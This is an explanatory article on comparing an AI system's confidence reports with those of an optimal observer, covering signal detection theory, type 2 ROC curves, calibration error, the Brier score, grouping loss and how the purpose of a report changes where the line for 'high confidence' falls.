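# Comparing an AI system's confidence with that of an optimal observer

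## Confidence, calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones

A confidence report is an answerer's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Experimental psychologists have collected such reports from people since the field's early days, and weather forecasters attach them to predictions of rain. AI researchers now collect them from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A radiologist who works with a diagnostic system can use its confidence reports to spend more time on the scans for which the system's confidence is low, provided that those answers are in fact more likely to be wrong.

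An optimal observer, often called an ideal observer in the literature, is a hypothetical decision-maker that uses all of a specified body of evidence correctly, so no system can be expected to perform better on that evidence. A real system may be uncertain because the evidence is poor, in which case the optimal observer would be uncertain too, or because it uses good evidence poorly. Comparing the system with the optimal observer can distinguish these two causes. The comparison uses a few measures, most of them borrowed from psychology and meteorology.

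In an experiment from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), a language model judges whether a sentence's tone is positive or negative, then rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The judgement of tone is a type 1 judgement, which is about the world. The confidence rating is a type 2 judgement, which is about whether the type 1 judgement is correct. A single trial cannot show whether the confidence was appropriate, since a report of 70% is compatible with both a correct answer and a wrong one. The experiment therefore used 20,000 sentences per model.

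Psychologists treat type 2 judgements as part of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. AI researchers use the word loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition and many uses that mean little more than a model revising its own output. The narrower question of how closely confidence follows correctness is better suited to comparison with an optimal observer.

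Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, while metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. If it attaches 84% confidence to every answer and 84% of its answers are right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Servajean and Servajean describe the reverse case, in which a participant reports 100% for every correct answer and 99% for every wrong one. Metacognitive sensitivity is then as high as it can be, because a user who noticed the pattern could pick out all the errors, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

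The second system's fault is easier to repair than the first's. Replacing "99%" with "0%" wherever it occurs would make its reports flawless. Relabelling can't help the first system, because its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Signal detection theory for a two-way choice

Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, makes these ideas precise. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, set out the standard version for two kinds of stimulus, S1 and S2 (say, negative and positive sentences). Each stimulus produces an amount of evidence, x, which tends to be higher for S2. Because x varies among stimuli of the same kind, the model assumes that its values for S1 and S2 follow two overlapping normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The observer answers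 "S2" when x exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, and "S1" otherwise.

The quantity d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the distributions coincide and the observer can only guess. At d' = 2, with both kinds of stimulus equally common and the criterion midway between the means, the observer is right about 84% of the time.

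An experimenter who cannot see x can still estimate d' from the answers. The hit rate H is the share of S2 stimuli that the observer calls S2, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of S1 stimuli that the observer wrongly calls S2. The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

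d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint. A positive c means that the observer demands strong evidence before answering "S2", and a negative c means that the observer gives that answer readily. Here are invented counts for two systems, each judging 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, with "positive" as S2.

| | Positive sentences called positive | Negative sentences called positive | Correct answers | d' | c |
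|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 84 | 16 | 168 of 200 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| System B | 93 | 31 | 162 of 200 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

For System A, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99, so d' is 1.99 (calculated from unrounded values) and c is zero. For System B, the two z values are 1.48 and −0.50. The systems tell the two kinds of sentence apart about equally well, and System B makes more mistakes only because it answers "positive" more readily.

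Accuracy alone can hide such a difference. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small language models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Nobody could tell from the accuracies that gemma-2-9b should call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

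### The type 2 ROC curve

The same reasoning applies to confidence, with "correct" and "wrong" answers replacing the two kinds of stimulus. Suppose System A uses three levels of confidence, and its 200 answers are distributed as follows.

| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84 | 4 | 95% |
| 90% | 56 | 11 | 84% |
| 80% | 28 | 17 | 62% |

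*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains how to turn such a table into a curve. If only the 99% reports count as high confidence, the type 2 hit rate (the share of correct answers given with high confidence) is 84/168, or 0.50, and the type 2 false-alarm rate (the same share for wrong answers) is 4/32, or 0.125. If the 90% reports also count, the rates rise to 0.83 and 0.47. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and joining the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

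The area under this curve, AUROC2, has a simple reading. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC2 = P(the correct answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two have equal confidence)

For System A the area is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Only the order of the reports matters, so the system that always reports 84% scores 0.5 and the one that reports 100% or 99% scores 1. The measure does not require a stated probability. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, computed it for language models from the average log-probability of the tokens, or word fragments, in each answer.

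Fleming and Lau advise against calculating a "type 2 d'" by putting the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates into the formula for d'. If the evidence for the type 1 judgement follows two normal distributions of equal spread, the distributions for correct and wrong answers are far from normal and differ in spread. The type 2 d' therefore shifts merely because an observer tends to give high ratings.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

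Calibration needs a measure of its own. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among all answers given with confidence p, a share p is correct, for every p. No finite set of answers can verify this for every value, so they sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically of equal width, and compare averages within each. Their summary figure, which they credit to earlier work by Naeini and colleagues, is the expected calibration error:

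ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. With ten bins, each of System A's three confidence levels falls in a separate bin. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 3.5, 6.4 and 17.8 percentage points, and weighting them by the number of answers gives an ECE of 0.077. System A is overconfident at all three levels.

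An older measure combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for forecasters, who could otherwise improve their marks by predicting something other than what they expected. For judgements of right and wrong, the usual form is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f_i − y_i)²

where f_i is the stated confidence in answer i and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The original formula in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sums over every possible outcome, so with two outcomes it gives twice this value and runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who cannot be certain gets the best expected score by stating the probability honestly. One who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself".

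Fleming and Lau give a decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, that shows how the two ingredients enter. Group the answers by stated confidence, and write f_j for the confidence in group j, a_j for the accuracy in that group and a for the accuracy overall. Then

Brier score = a(1 − a) + Σ (n_j / n)(f_j − a_j)² − Σ (n_j / n)(a_j − a)²

The first term depends only on how often the system is right. The second is a calibration penalty. The third, called resolution, grows as the groups differ more in accuracy, and it lowers the score. For System A the terms are 0.134, 0.009 and 0.016, which makes 0.127. The three systems met so far, all supposed to be right 84% of the time, compare like this:

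| Confidence reports | AUROC2 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 84% | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.134 |
| System A (99%, 90% or 80%) | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.127 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 1.00 | 0.158 | 0.157 |

Which system looks best depends on the measure, and something similar happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares several confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. Confidence stated in words had the lowest ECE, 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers. But the stated confidence, once converted to probabilities, mostly stayed close to the overall accuracy, much like that of the system that always reports 84%. Agreement among answers had twice the resolution and a better Brier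 score, 0.147 against 0.171. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise its own mistakes.

### Where an AI system's confidence comes from

A person in a psychology experiment gives one confidence rating, but a language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. The model computes a score, or logit, for each token that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. In a two-way choice, the difference between the two answers' scores, called the answer-logit difference, indicates how strongly the model favours one of them. Researchers can also sample an answer to the same question many times and count how often the samples agree, or ask the model how confident it is and take the number or phrase in its reply as its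 verbal confidence. Asking is often the only direct way to get a rating, because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*).

These signals can disagree widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports mean verbal confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token-probability confidence on the same items. A constant offset would harm only calibration, but the signals also rank the answers differently. In the Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between raw verbal confidence and the other signals. Even two forms of verbal confidence, a 0–100 scale and a set of five verbal labels, had a rank correlation of only 0.13 on the same questions. On the numerical scale, nearly nine in ten replies were 90 or higher.

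Token probabilities are not a fixed property of the model either. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its verbal confidence constant and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC2 of the token probabilities was 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. Verbal confidence averaged 0.70, so it was a better signal than token probabilities measured after the bare question, but a worse one than those measured after the original prompt.

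Verbal confidence and token probabilities may disagree partly because they carry different information. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, internal activity just after the answer explained variation in verbal confidence that token probabilities did not. A figure for "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless the reader knows which signal the researchers used and how they obtained it.

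### What counts as a good score

Whether an AUROC2 of 0.75, like System A's, is a good result depends on the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of an observer at chance on a two-way choice. Its correct answers are lucky guesses that nothing in the evidence distinguishes from its errors, so an AUROC2 of 0.5 is the best anyone could expect. As d' rises, more of the correct answers rest on strong evidence, and the attainable AUROC2 rises too. The attainable AUROC2 also depends on the position of the criterion.

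Servajean and Servajean compared three models on three tasks and found that AUROC2 largely followed d', with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached an AUROC2 of 0.80 when judging the tone of sentences, where its d' was 3.2. Mistral-Medium-2508 reached 0.67 when telling spoken sentences from written ones, where its d' was 2.3. But by meta-d', a measure that takes type 1 performance into account, Mistral's ratings came closer to what an optimal observer with the same d' could have achieved, at 77% against DeepSeek's 69%. An AUROC2 of 0.75 might likewise be close to the best the evidence allowed or well below it, so it cannot be judged good or bad without knowing that limit.

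## What makes a confidence report optimal

The optimal observer sets that limit. The idea began in physics and engineering. In the 1940s Hessel de Vries and Albert Rose calculated the faintest spot of light a perfect detector could find against a lit background. Light arrives as photons in randomly varying numbers, so even a perfect detector misses some spots, and its threshold rises with the square root of the background's intensity. Engineers studying signals in noisy communication channels developed the theory in the 1950s. A textbook by David Green and John Swets (1966) became the classic account for psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli.

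People usually do worse than the optimal observer. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, argues that this is no reason to reject the theory, which describes the factors that limit performance rather than how people perform. A large shortfall means that the person loses information somewhere after the point at which the optimal observer was placed. The encyclopedia article *Ideal observer theory* (2008) recommends comparison with the optimum to correct scores for task difficulty.

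A confidence report can be optimal only relative to a goal, so Maniscalco and colleagues speak only of "optimality *for* X". The natural goal is to report the posterior confidence, which is the probability that the chosen answer is correct given the evidence. An observer who does this is perfectly calibrated, gets the best expected Brier score, and reaches the highest AUROC2 that the evidence permits for those answers. Any other ordering would lower the AUROC2 because it would sometimes rank a less probable answer above a more probable one.

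### Optimal on what evidence?

"Given the evidence" is the harder part of the definition, because the evidence depends on where it is measured. Geisler treats vision as a series of stages, in which the optics of the eye, the photoreceptors and the later nerve cells each pass on some of the information they receive and lose the rest. An optimal observer can be defined at any stage. If it performs much better on the light entering the eye than on the signals leaving the photoreceptors, the difference measures what was lost in between. The same task therefore has several optimal observers, and a claim that someone performs "optimally" is unclear unless it specifies which one.

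Three benchmarks are useful for judging an AI system's confidence. A full-information observer has the whole stimulus and knows the rule that generated it. An internal-evidence observer has only what the system itself extracted from the stimulus, but uses it perfectly. A perfect-ordering oracle knows which answers are right.

An invented example shows how the benchmarks differ. A question has two equally likely answers, and the prompt contains three clues, each of which independently points to the right answer 80% of the time. A system takes in only the first clue, answers accordingly and always reports 80% confidence. Each benchmark would rate these answers as follows.

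| Who rates the system's answers | Confidence | AUROC2 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Always 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Internal-evidence observer (first clue) | Always 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Full-information observer (all three clues) | 98%, 80% or 20% | 0.90 | 0.085 |
| Perfect-ordering oracle | 100% or 0% | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The full-information observer reports 98% when both of the other clues agree with the system's answer, which happens in 52% of cases. It reports 80% when one agrees and one disagrees (32% of cases), and 20% when both disagree (16%). If it could answer for itself, it would give the answer that most of the clues support and be right 90% of the time.

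The system matches the internal-evidence observer exactly but falls far short of the other two benchmarks. Training in self-assessment would not close this gap, because the system needs to use the other two clues.

The remaining gap to the oracle comes from the limits of the evidence. In 0.8% of cases, all three clues point to the wrong answer, and the best report on that evidence is 98% confidence in it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls such irreducible uncertainty Bayes noise. Its formula for the oracle's performance assumes no Bayes noise, so even an observer who uses the evidence perfectly falls short of the oracle on ambiguous questions. The oracle is a convenient benchmark because it requires only a list of right and wrong answers, but falling short of it doesn't prove bad judgement.

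The internal-evidence observer is the fairest standard for self-assessment and the hardest to specify. In the narrow version, the observer has only the evidence variable x, which determines the answer. A broader version would include everything in the system's internal activity that bears on correctness, even if the answer did not depend on it. A system that is optimal by the narrow standard could still fail to use some of this additional information. Servajean and Servajean use the narrow version when they write that d' determines how much information is available for the confidence judgement. They allow for an exception when more information accumulates between the answer and the rating, since confidence can then separate right answers from wrong ones better than the narrow version's supposed optimum.

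### Calibrated reports that waste evidence

The system with one clue is perfectly calibrated, so a perfectly calibrated report may still not be optimal in the full-information sense. The system reports 80% in cases where the probability given all the clues is 98%, 80% or 20%, and the errors cancel out. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies the loss from giving such cases the same confidence, called the grouping loss. In the example, the grouping loss is 0.075, which is the whole difference between the system's Brier score and the full-information observer's.

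Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that even a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can have this fault. For example, an observer could go with the majority of the three clues and always report 90% confidence. Nobody could answer more accurately from the clues, and the reports would match the observer's accuracy, but they would not distinguish unanimous clues (98%) from divided ones (80%).

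*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) calls the same loss the "information gap." In one of its examples, an estimate uses only the first component of the data. The estimate is perfectly calibrated for that component, so its entire shortfall from the full posterior comes from the information it leaves out.

Researchers can look for the loss without knowing the true probabilities. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies a method from Perez-Lebel and colleagues to language models. The method divides answers with the same stated confidence into subgroups and compares their error rates. If the rates differ, the model has given the same confidence to answers that are not equally likely to be correct. The result is a lower bound on the loss, because answers within each subgroup may still differ in this way.

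A grouping loss can arise because a system lacked some of the evidence or because its confidence reports left out evidence it had, and the loss alone does not show which. The observer who follows the majority and always reports 90% must have taken in all three clues, since its answers depend on them, but its constant reports don't use all of that evidence. The system that reads one clue never had the other two. Both are calibrated and have a grouping loss, but only the majority-follower falls short of the internal-evidence observer.

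### Deriving the optimal confidence for a two-way choice

In the signal detection model the optimal report has a simple formula. Let S1 and S2 be equally common, and measure x from the midpoint between their distributions, in standard deviations, so that the means lie at −d'/2 and +d'/2. Bayes' rule starts from the likelihood ratio, which compares how readily each kind of stimulus produces the observed x:

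f(x | S2) / f(x | S1) = exp(−½(x − d'/2)²) / exp(−½(x + d'/2)²) = exp(d'x)

The terms in x² cancel because the two distributions have the same spread. With equal priors the ratio is also the odds that the stimulus was S2, and odds of exp(d'x) correspond to a probability of

P(S2 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d'x))

The optimal observer answers "S2" when x is positive and "S1" when it is negative. By symmetry, its confidence in either answer is

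posterior confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d'|x|))

With d' = 2, confidence is 50% at the midpoint, 73% at |x| = 0.5, 88% at |x| = 1 and 98% at |x| = 2. The average confidence over all trials equals the observer's accuracy, 84.1%.

The formula requires d' as well as x. At |x| = 1, the optimal report is 88% if d' is 2, but only 73% if d' is 1. An observer that overestimated its own d' would be overconfident throughout, but it would still rank its answers correctly because its confidence would still rise with |x|. As long as every question has the same d', a mistake about d' worsens calibration but doesn't change AUROC2.

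If one kind of stimulus is more common, the optimal observer adds the log of the prior odds to d'x. If d' is 2 and S1 is twice as common as S2, evidence half a standard deviation on the S1 side of the midpoint warrants 84% confidence, while evidence equally far on the S2 side warrants only 58%. The best cut-off also moves, to a point that Maniscalco and colleagues give as ln[p(S1)/p(S2)]/d', or 0.35 here.

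An observer can also give a poor answer and still assess it well. System B, described earlier, calls sentences positive too readily because its cut-off lies 0.49 below the midpoint, even though both kinds of sentence are equally common. When x is −0.4, it answers "positive", but the formula gives only a 31% chance that the sentence is positive. The optimal confidence in System B's answer is therefore 31%, which means the opposite answer is more likely to be right. Servajean and Servajean observed something like this when their models judged the tone of sentences. When Mistral-Medium-2508 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave their answers the lowest of the five confidence ratings, those answers were right less than half the time. Such answers made up only 1.9% and 0.8% of trials, respectively, and the researchers attribute them to the placement of the cut-offs.

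For a person, x varies because the same stimulus produces a slightly different internal response each time. Many language models give the same answer scores whenever the same input goes through the same computation, so Kumaran and colleagues use variation across images instead. Two images can have the same difference in contrast, for instance, but different arrangements of visual elements, which should not affect the answer. The model's internal evidence differs between them, and this spread across images replaces the noise in a person's responses. The formula then applies to a collection of questions, and the "chance" that an answer is right is a share of that collection.

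### How high AUROC2 can go

The formula also gives the ceiling for AUROC2. For an unbiased observer, write q for the error rate, which is Φ(−d'/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r for Φ(−d'/√2). Integrating over the evidence behind correct and wrong answers gives

AUROC2 = (q − q²/2 − r/2) / (q(1 − q))

| d' | Accuracy | Optimal AUROC2 | Answers that warrant more than 90% confidence |
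|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 48% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 79% |

The observer's self-assessment is perfect in every row, so AUROC2 rises from 0.50 to 0.90 only because the task gets easier. The last column varies even more. An observer that almost never reports 90% confidence may be doing exactly what it should at d' = 1, but is badly underconfident at d' = 3.

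System A had an AUROC2 of 0.75 and a d' of 1.99. An optimal observer with that d' reaches 0.80 if it can report any probability, and 0.77 if it has only System A's three confidence levels and uses them in the same proportions. System A's ordering is therefore close to the best possible. If d' were 3, the optimal observer's ceiling would be 0.90, and a score of 0.75 would miss more than a third of the possible improvement over chance. If d' were 1, 0.75 would be above the ceiling, a sign that confidence drew on evidence that the answer did not use or that the model of two equal normal distributions was wrong.

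### When distance from the cut-off misleads

In the standard case, where the two distributions have the same spread, confidence depends only on how far x lies from the midpoint, which is also the best cut-off, and it rises with that distance. When the spreads differ, evidence farther from the cut-off doesn't always warrant higher confidence.

With means μ1 and μ2 and standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the log likelihood ratio in favour of S2 is

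ln(σ1/σ2) + (x − μ1)²/(2σ1²) − (x − μ2)²/(2σ2²)

The terms in x² no longer cancel, so the ratio is a quadratic function of x. For example, two categories might both be centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 (narrow) and 3 (wide). The best policy is then to answer "narrow" between two cut-offs, at about −1.57 and +1.57, and "wide" outside them. At x = 0 the evidence is 1.57 from either cut-off, the greatest distance possible for a "narrow" answer, and the optimal confidence is 75%. At x = 3 the evidence is 1.43 from the nearest cut-off, but the optimal confidence in "wide" is 95%. An observer who based confidence on distance from the nearest cut-off would wrongly be more confident in the first answer.

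Basing confidence on distance from the cut-off can fail even when the categories have different means. For example, S1 might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and S2 mean 2 and standard deviation 2. An observer with a single cut-off at 1.24, where the two are equally probable, would answer "S1" at x = −3 and be very confident because x is far from the cut-off. But that answer has only a 34% chance of being right, because S2's wider spread makes it produce values this extreme more often than S1 does.

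In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) had eleven people classify tilted shapes and rate their confidence on a four-point scale. In Task A, the two categories had different average tilts but the same spread, and in Task B, they had the same average but different spreads. The researchers also varied how clearly people could see the tilt by changing either the contrast or how elongated an ellipse was.

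Visibility matters because a blurred measurement deserves less trust. If σ is the noise in the measurement, σ_C the spread of each category and ±μ_C the category averages, the log posterior ratio in Task A is

2xμ_C / (σ² + σ_C²)

With μ_C, σ_C and x all equal to 1, the optimal confidence is 73% when σ is 1 and 60% when σ is 2. An observer who knows only x cannot tell these cases apart. In Task B the noise level σ also shifts the two cut-offs, so the observer needs to know σ even to choose the best answer.

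People did take visibility into account, since a model that ignored it fitted their responses far worse than a Bayesian model. But two simpler models, in which the cut-offs shift as a linear or quadratic function of the noise, fitted better than the Bayesian one, even after Adler and Ma allowed it some noise in the decision. Letting the Bayesian observer hold mistaken beliefs about the spread of the categories improved its fit, but the simpler models still fitted better. These simpler rules come close to the optimal responses without calculating a probability, so reports that resemble the optimum are weak evidence that anything like Bayes' rule produced them.

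### Evidence in many dimensions

A single number x cannot represent every kind of evidence. An observer may gather evidence for each possible answer separately, so that a two-way choice has two evidence values, x1 and x2. If both have the same noise, the optimal confidence depends only on the difference between them, so raising both by the same amount should not change it.

People's confidence reports are often not optimal. When the evidence for both options increases together, people become more confident although their accuracy stays the same. Psychologists call this the positive evidence bias, and many regard it as a flaw in human metacognition.

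Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces*, argue that such reports can be optimal for an observer who considers more possibilities than the experimenter offers. Someone asked whether a stimulus is s1 or s2 may also consider s3, s4 and so on up to s_k. If all are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence for the true one has mean μ while the rest have mean zero, all with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior confidence in the chosen option a is

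exp(μx_a) / [exp(μx_1) + exp(μx_2) + … + exp(μx_k)]

This function is the softmax, which also converts a language model's answer scores into token probabilities. Setting μ to 1 and the evidence for every unoffered possibility to zero gives the following values.

| Evidence for chosen and rejected option | Confidence with 2 possibilities | Confidence with 10 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 41% |
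| 3 and 2 | 73% | 57% |

The difference in evidence between the two options is the same in both rows. With two possibilities, confidence stays the same. With ten, it rises by 16 points, because stronger evidence for the chosen option also counts against the eight possibilities that were not offered as options. In the first row, with ten possibilities, confidence is about four times as sensitive to evidence for the chosen option as to evidence for the rejected one. An experimenter who considered only s1 and s2 would mistake this unequal sensitivity for a bias.

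Kozyra and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image-recognition networks trained to classify between two and ten different handwritten digits and report confidence. Each network saw high-contrast digits under heavy noise and fainter digits under light noise, with the contrast adjusted so that accuracy was 55% for both. The networks were more confident about the high-contrast digits, and the difference was larger in networks trained on more digits. This fits the theory, although the networks do not implement its equations and might show the pattern for other reasons.

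In a rival explanation, the bias really is a shortcut. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) models a circuit with two kinds of unit. One kind computes the difference in evidence between the options and determines the choice, while the other adds up the evidence for one option, largely regardless of the alternative, and determines confidence. This model reproduced people's accuracy, reaction times and confidence better than a version that based confidence on the difference.

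The two accounts disagree about which possibilities the observer considers. Kozyra and colleagues propose testing this by leading people to expect a richer set of stimuli, keeping the actual stimuli the same, and seeing whether the bias grows. But even if they are right, the observer's confidence is optimal only relative to its own assumptions. In an experiment with just two stimuli, answers like those in the table would be right 73% of the time, so reports of 41% and 57% are too low. In their simulations, considering the extra possibilities left accuracy unchanged but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A full-information observer, who knows that only two stimuli can occur, would do better.

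Kumaran and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for language models. A model might have to decide which of two items it has encountered more often during an experiment, but be unable to separate familiarity gained there from familiarity acquired elsewhere. Its confidence might be exactly right for its combined sense of familiarity, yet look irregular when researchers plot it against the number of times each item appeared in the experiment.

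### Confidence before and after reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce new evidence as they go. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two probabilities that such a model could report:

confidence before reasoning = P(correct | prompt)

confidence after reasoning = P(correct | prompt, reasoning trace, answer)

Before the model reasons, there is no answer to assess, so the best report is the share of attempts at the prompt that would succeed, given how the model currently works. After it reasons, the report should give the probability that this particular attempt succeeded. The written steps may contain evidence about that, such as a check that worked or a contradiction.

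Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. In half of the attempts it finds a way to check the result, and 90% of those are correct, against 30% of the others. The optimal report is 60% before reasoning in every attempt, and afterwards it is 90% if the model found a check and 30% if it didn't. The average is still 60%, as it must be if both reports are optimal, but the expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.15, and AUROC2 across repeated attempts at this problem rises from 0.50 to 0.81. Someone who compared the report made before reasoning with the outcome of each attempt would conclude that the model could not recognise its own mistakes, even though it had not yet made them when it gave the report.

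The statement of a mathematical problem usually determines the right answer, so an observer with the full problem and unlimited time to calculate would know whether any finished solution was correct. For finished answers, this full-information observer is therefore equivalent to the oracle. Before the model reasons, even this observer could do no better than 60%, because it would know the right answer but not which answer the model was about to give.

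The distinction also affects training. Finlay and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs, to train a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. They rewarded the earlier figure for being close to the success rate over a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the later one for being close to 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. They kept a separate reward for correct answers, since a model trained only for calibration could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

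Scoring a confidence report against the wrong target does more harm when the report is made after reasoning than when it is made before. If a report made before reasoning is scored against single attempts, the training signal is noisier, but the optimal report is still the success rate because squared error is lowest at the average outcome. If a report made after reasoning is scored against the group's success rate, the scoring gives almost no reward for using the reasoning trace, which may contain the best evidence about that attempt.

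On a set of mathematical problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with both reports had an expected calibration error 52.5% lower than that of the best single-report alternative. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC2, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the highest. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the calibration error was again the lowest, but the Brier score and AUROC2 were only competitive. Matching each report to its own target helped most on questions unlike those used in training, where it lowered the calibration error on every set Finlay and colleagues tried.

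## How the purpose of a report changes the optimum

Even when an observer knows the exact probability that it is correct, the best way to turn that probability into a report depends on the report's purpose. A radiologist may want a warning only when a diagnosis is more likely wrong than right. A company that lets an AI system act without supervision may want "high confidence" to mean that errors are rare. The best threshold between "low" and "high" therefore differs between the two cases, even if the posterior confidence is the same.

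### Where to draw the line for "high confidence"

Maniscalco and colleagues derive the best threshold for high confidence for each of four goals in the standard two-way model. In the examples below, S1 and S2 are equally common, and an answer gets high confidence when |x| exceeds this threshold.

One goal is to maximize type 2 accuracy, the share of trials on which the rating matches the outcome (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one). An observer that answers optimally can do this by always reporting high confidence, because even its weakest answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Low confidence is useful only for flagging answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. System B gives such answers when x is between −0.49 and 0, so it should report low confidence there.

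Another goal is reward. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer given with high confidence, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing when it reports low confidence. High confidence pays only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, the threshold depends on the ratio Q:

Q = (gain from "low" over "high" when wrong) / (gain from "high" over "low" when right)

threshold = ln(Q) / d'

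Here Q is 3, and at d' = 2 the threshold is 0.55.

The observer may instead want to say "high confidence" only above some target probability of being correct, such as 80%. Setting the formula for posterior confidence equal to the target p_T and solving for |x| gives

threshold = ln[p_T / (1 − p_T)] / d'

For a target of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the threshold is ln(4)/d', which is 0.69 at d' = 2 and 1.39 at d' = 1. This is the reward formula with the odds in place of Q. An observer that reserves high confidence for answers at least 90% likely to be right (odds of 9 to 1) therefore acts as if avoiding a high-confidence error mattered nine times as much as gaining a high-confidence success.

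The target is the minimum probability of being right for each high-confidence answer, so the average across those answers is higher. At d' = 2, an observer with the 80% target gives high confidence to 67% of its answers, and 93% of those are right. If only the average had to reach 80%, the observer could give high confidence to every answer, since 84% of all its answers are right.

The last goal is to maximise the type 2 hit rate minus the type 2 false-alarm rate. For "S2" answers, the threshold is ln(H/F)/d', where H and F are the type 1 hit and false-alarm rates. An unbiased observer then gives high confidence to every answer that is more likely to be right than its average answer.

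| Goal | Threshold at d' = 1 | At d' = 2 | At d' = 3 | Answers with high confidence at d' = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reward with Q = 3 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 73% |
| At least 80% likely to be right | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 60% |

The thresholds for reward and for the 80% target fall steeply as d' rises, while the one for hit rate minus false-alarm rate hardly moves. Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that this might explain experiments in which people seem to keep a fixed threshold when the difficulty changes. A fixed threshold is a mistake if the goal is to meet a fixed target, but close to optimal if the goal is to separate right answers from wrong ones with a two-level rating. The second goal also makes ratings hard to compare across observers, because an answer that is 80% likely to be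 right should get a high rating from an observer at d' = 1, whose average is 69%, but a low rating from one at d' = 3, whose average is 93%.

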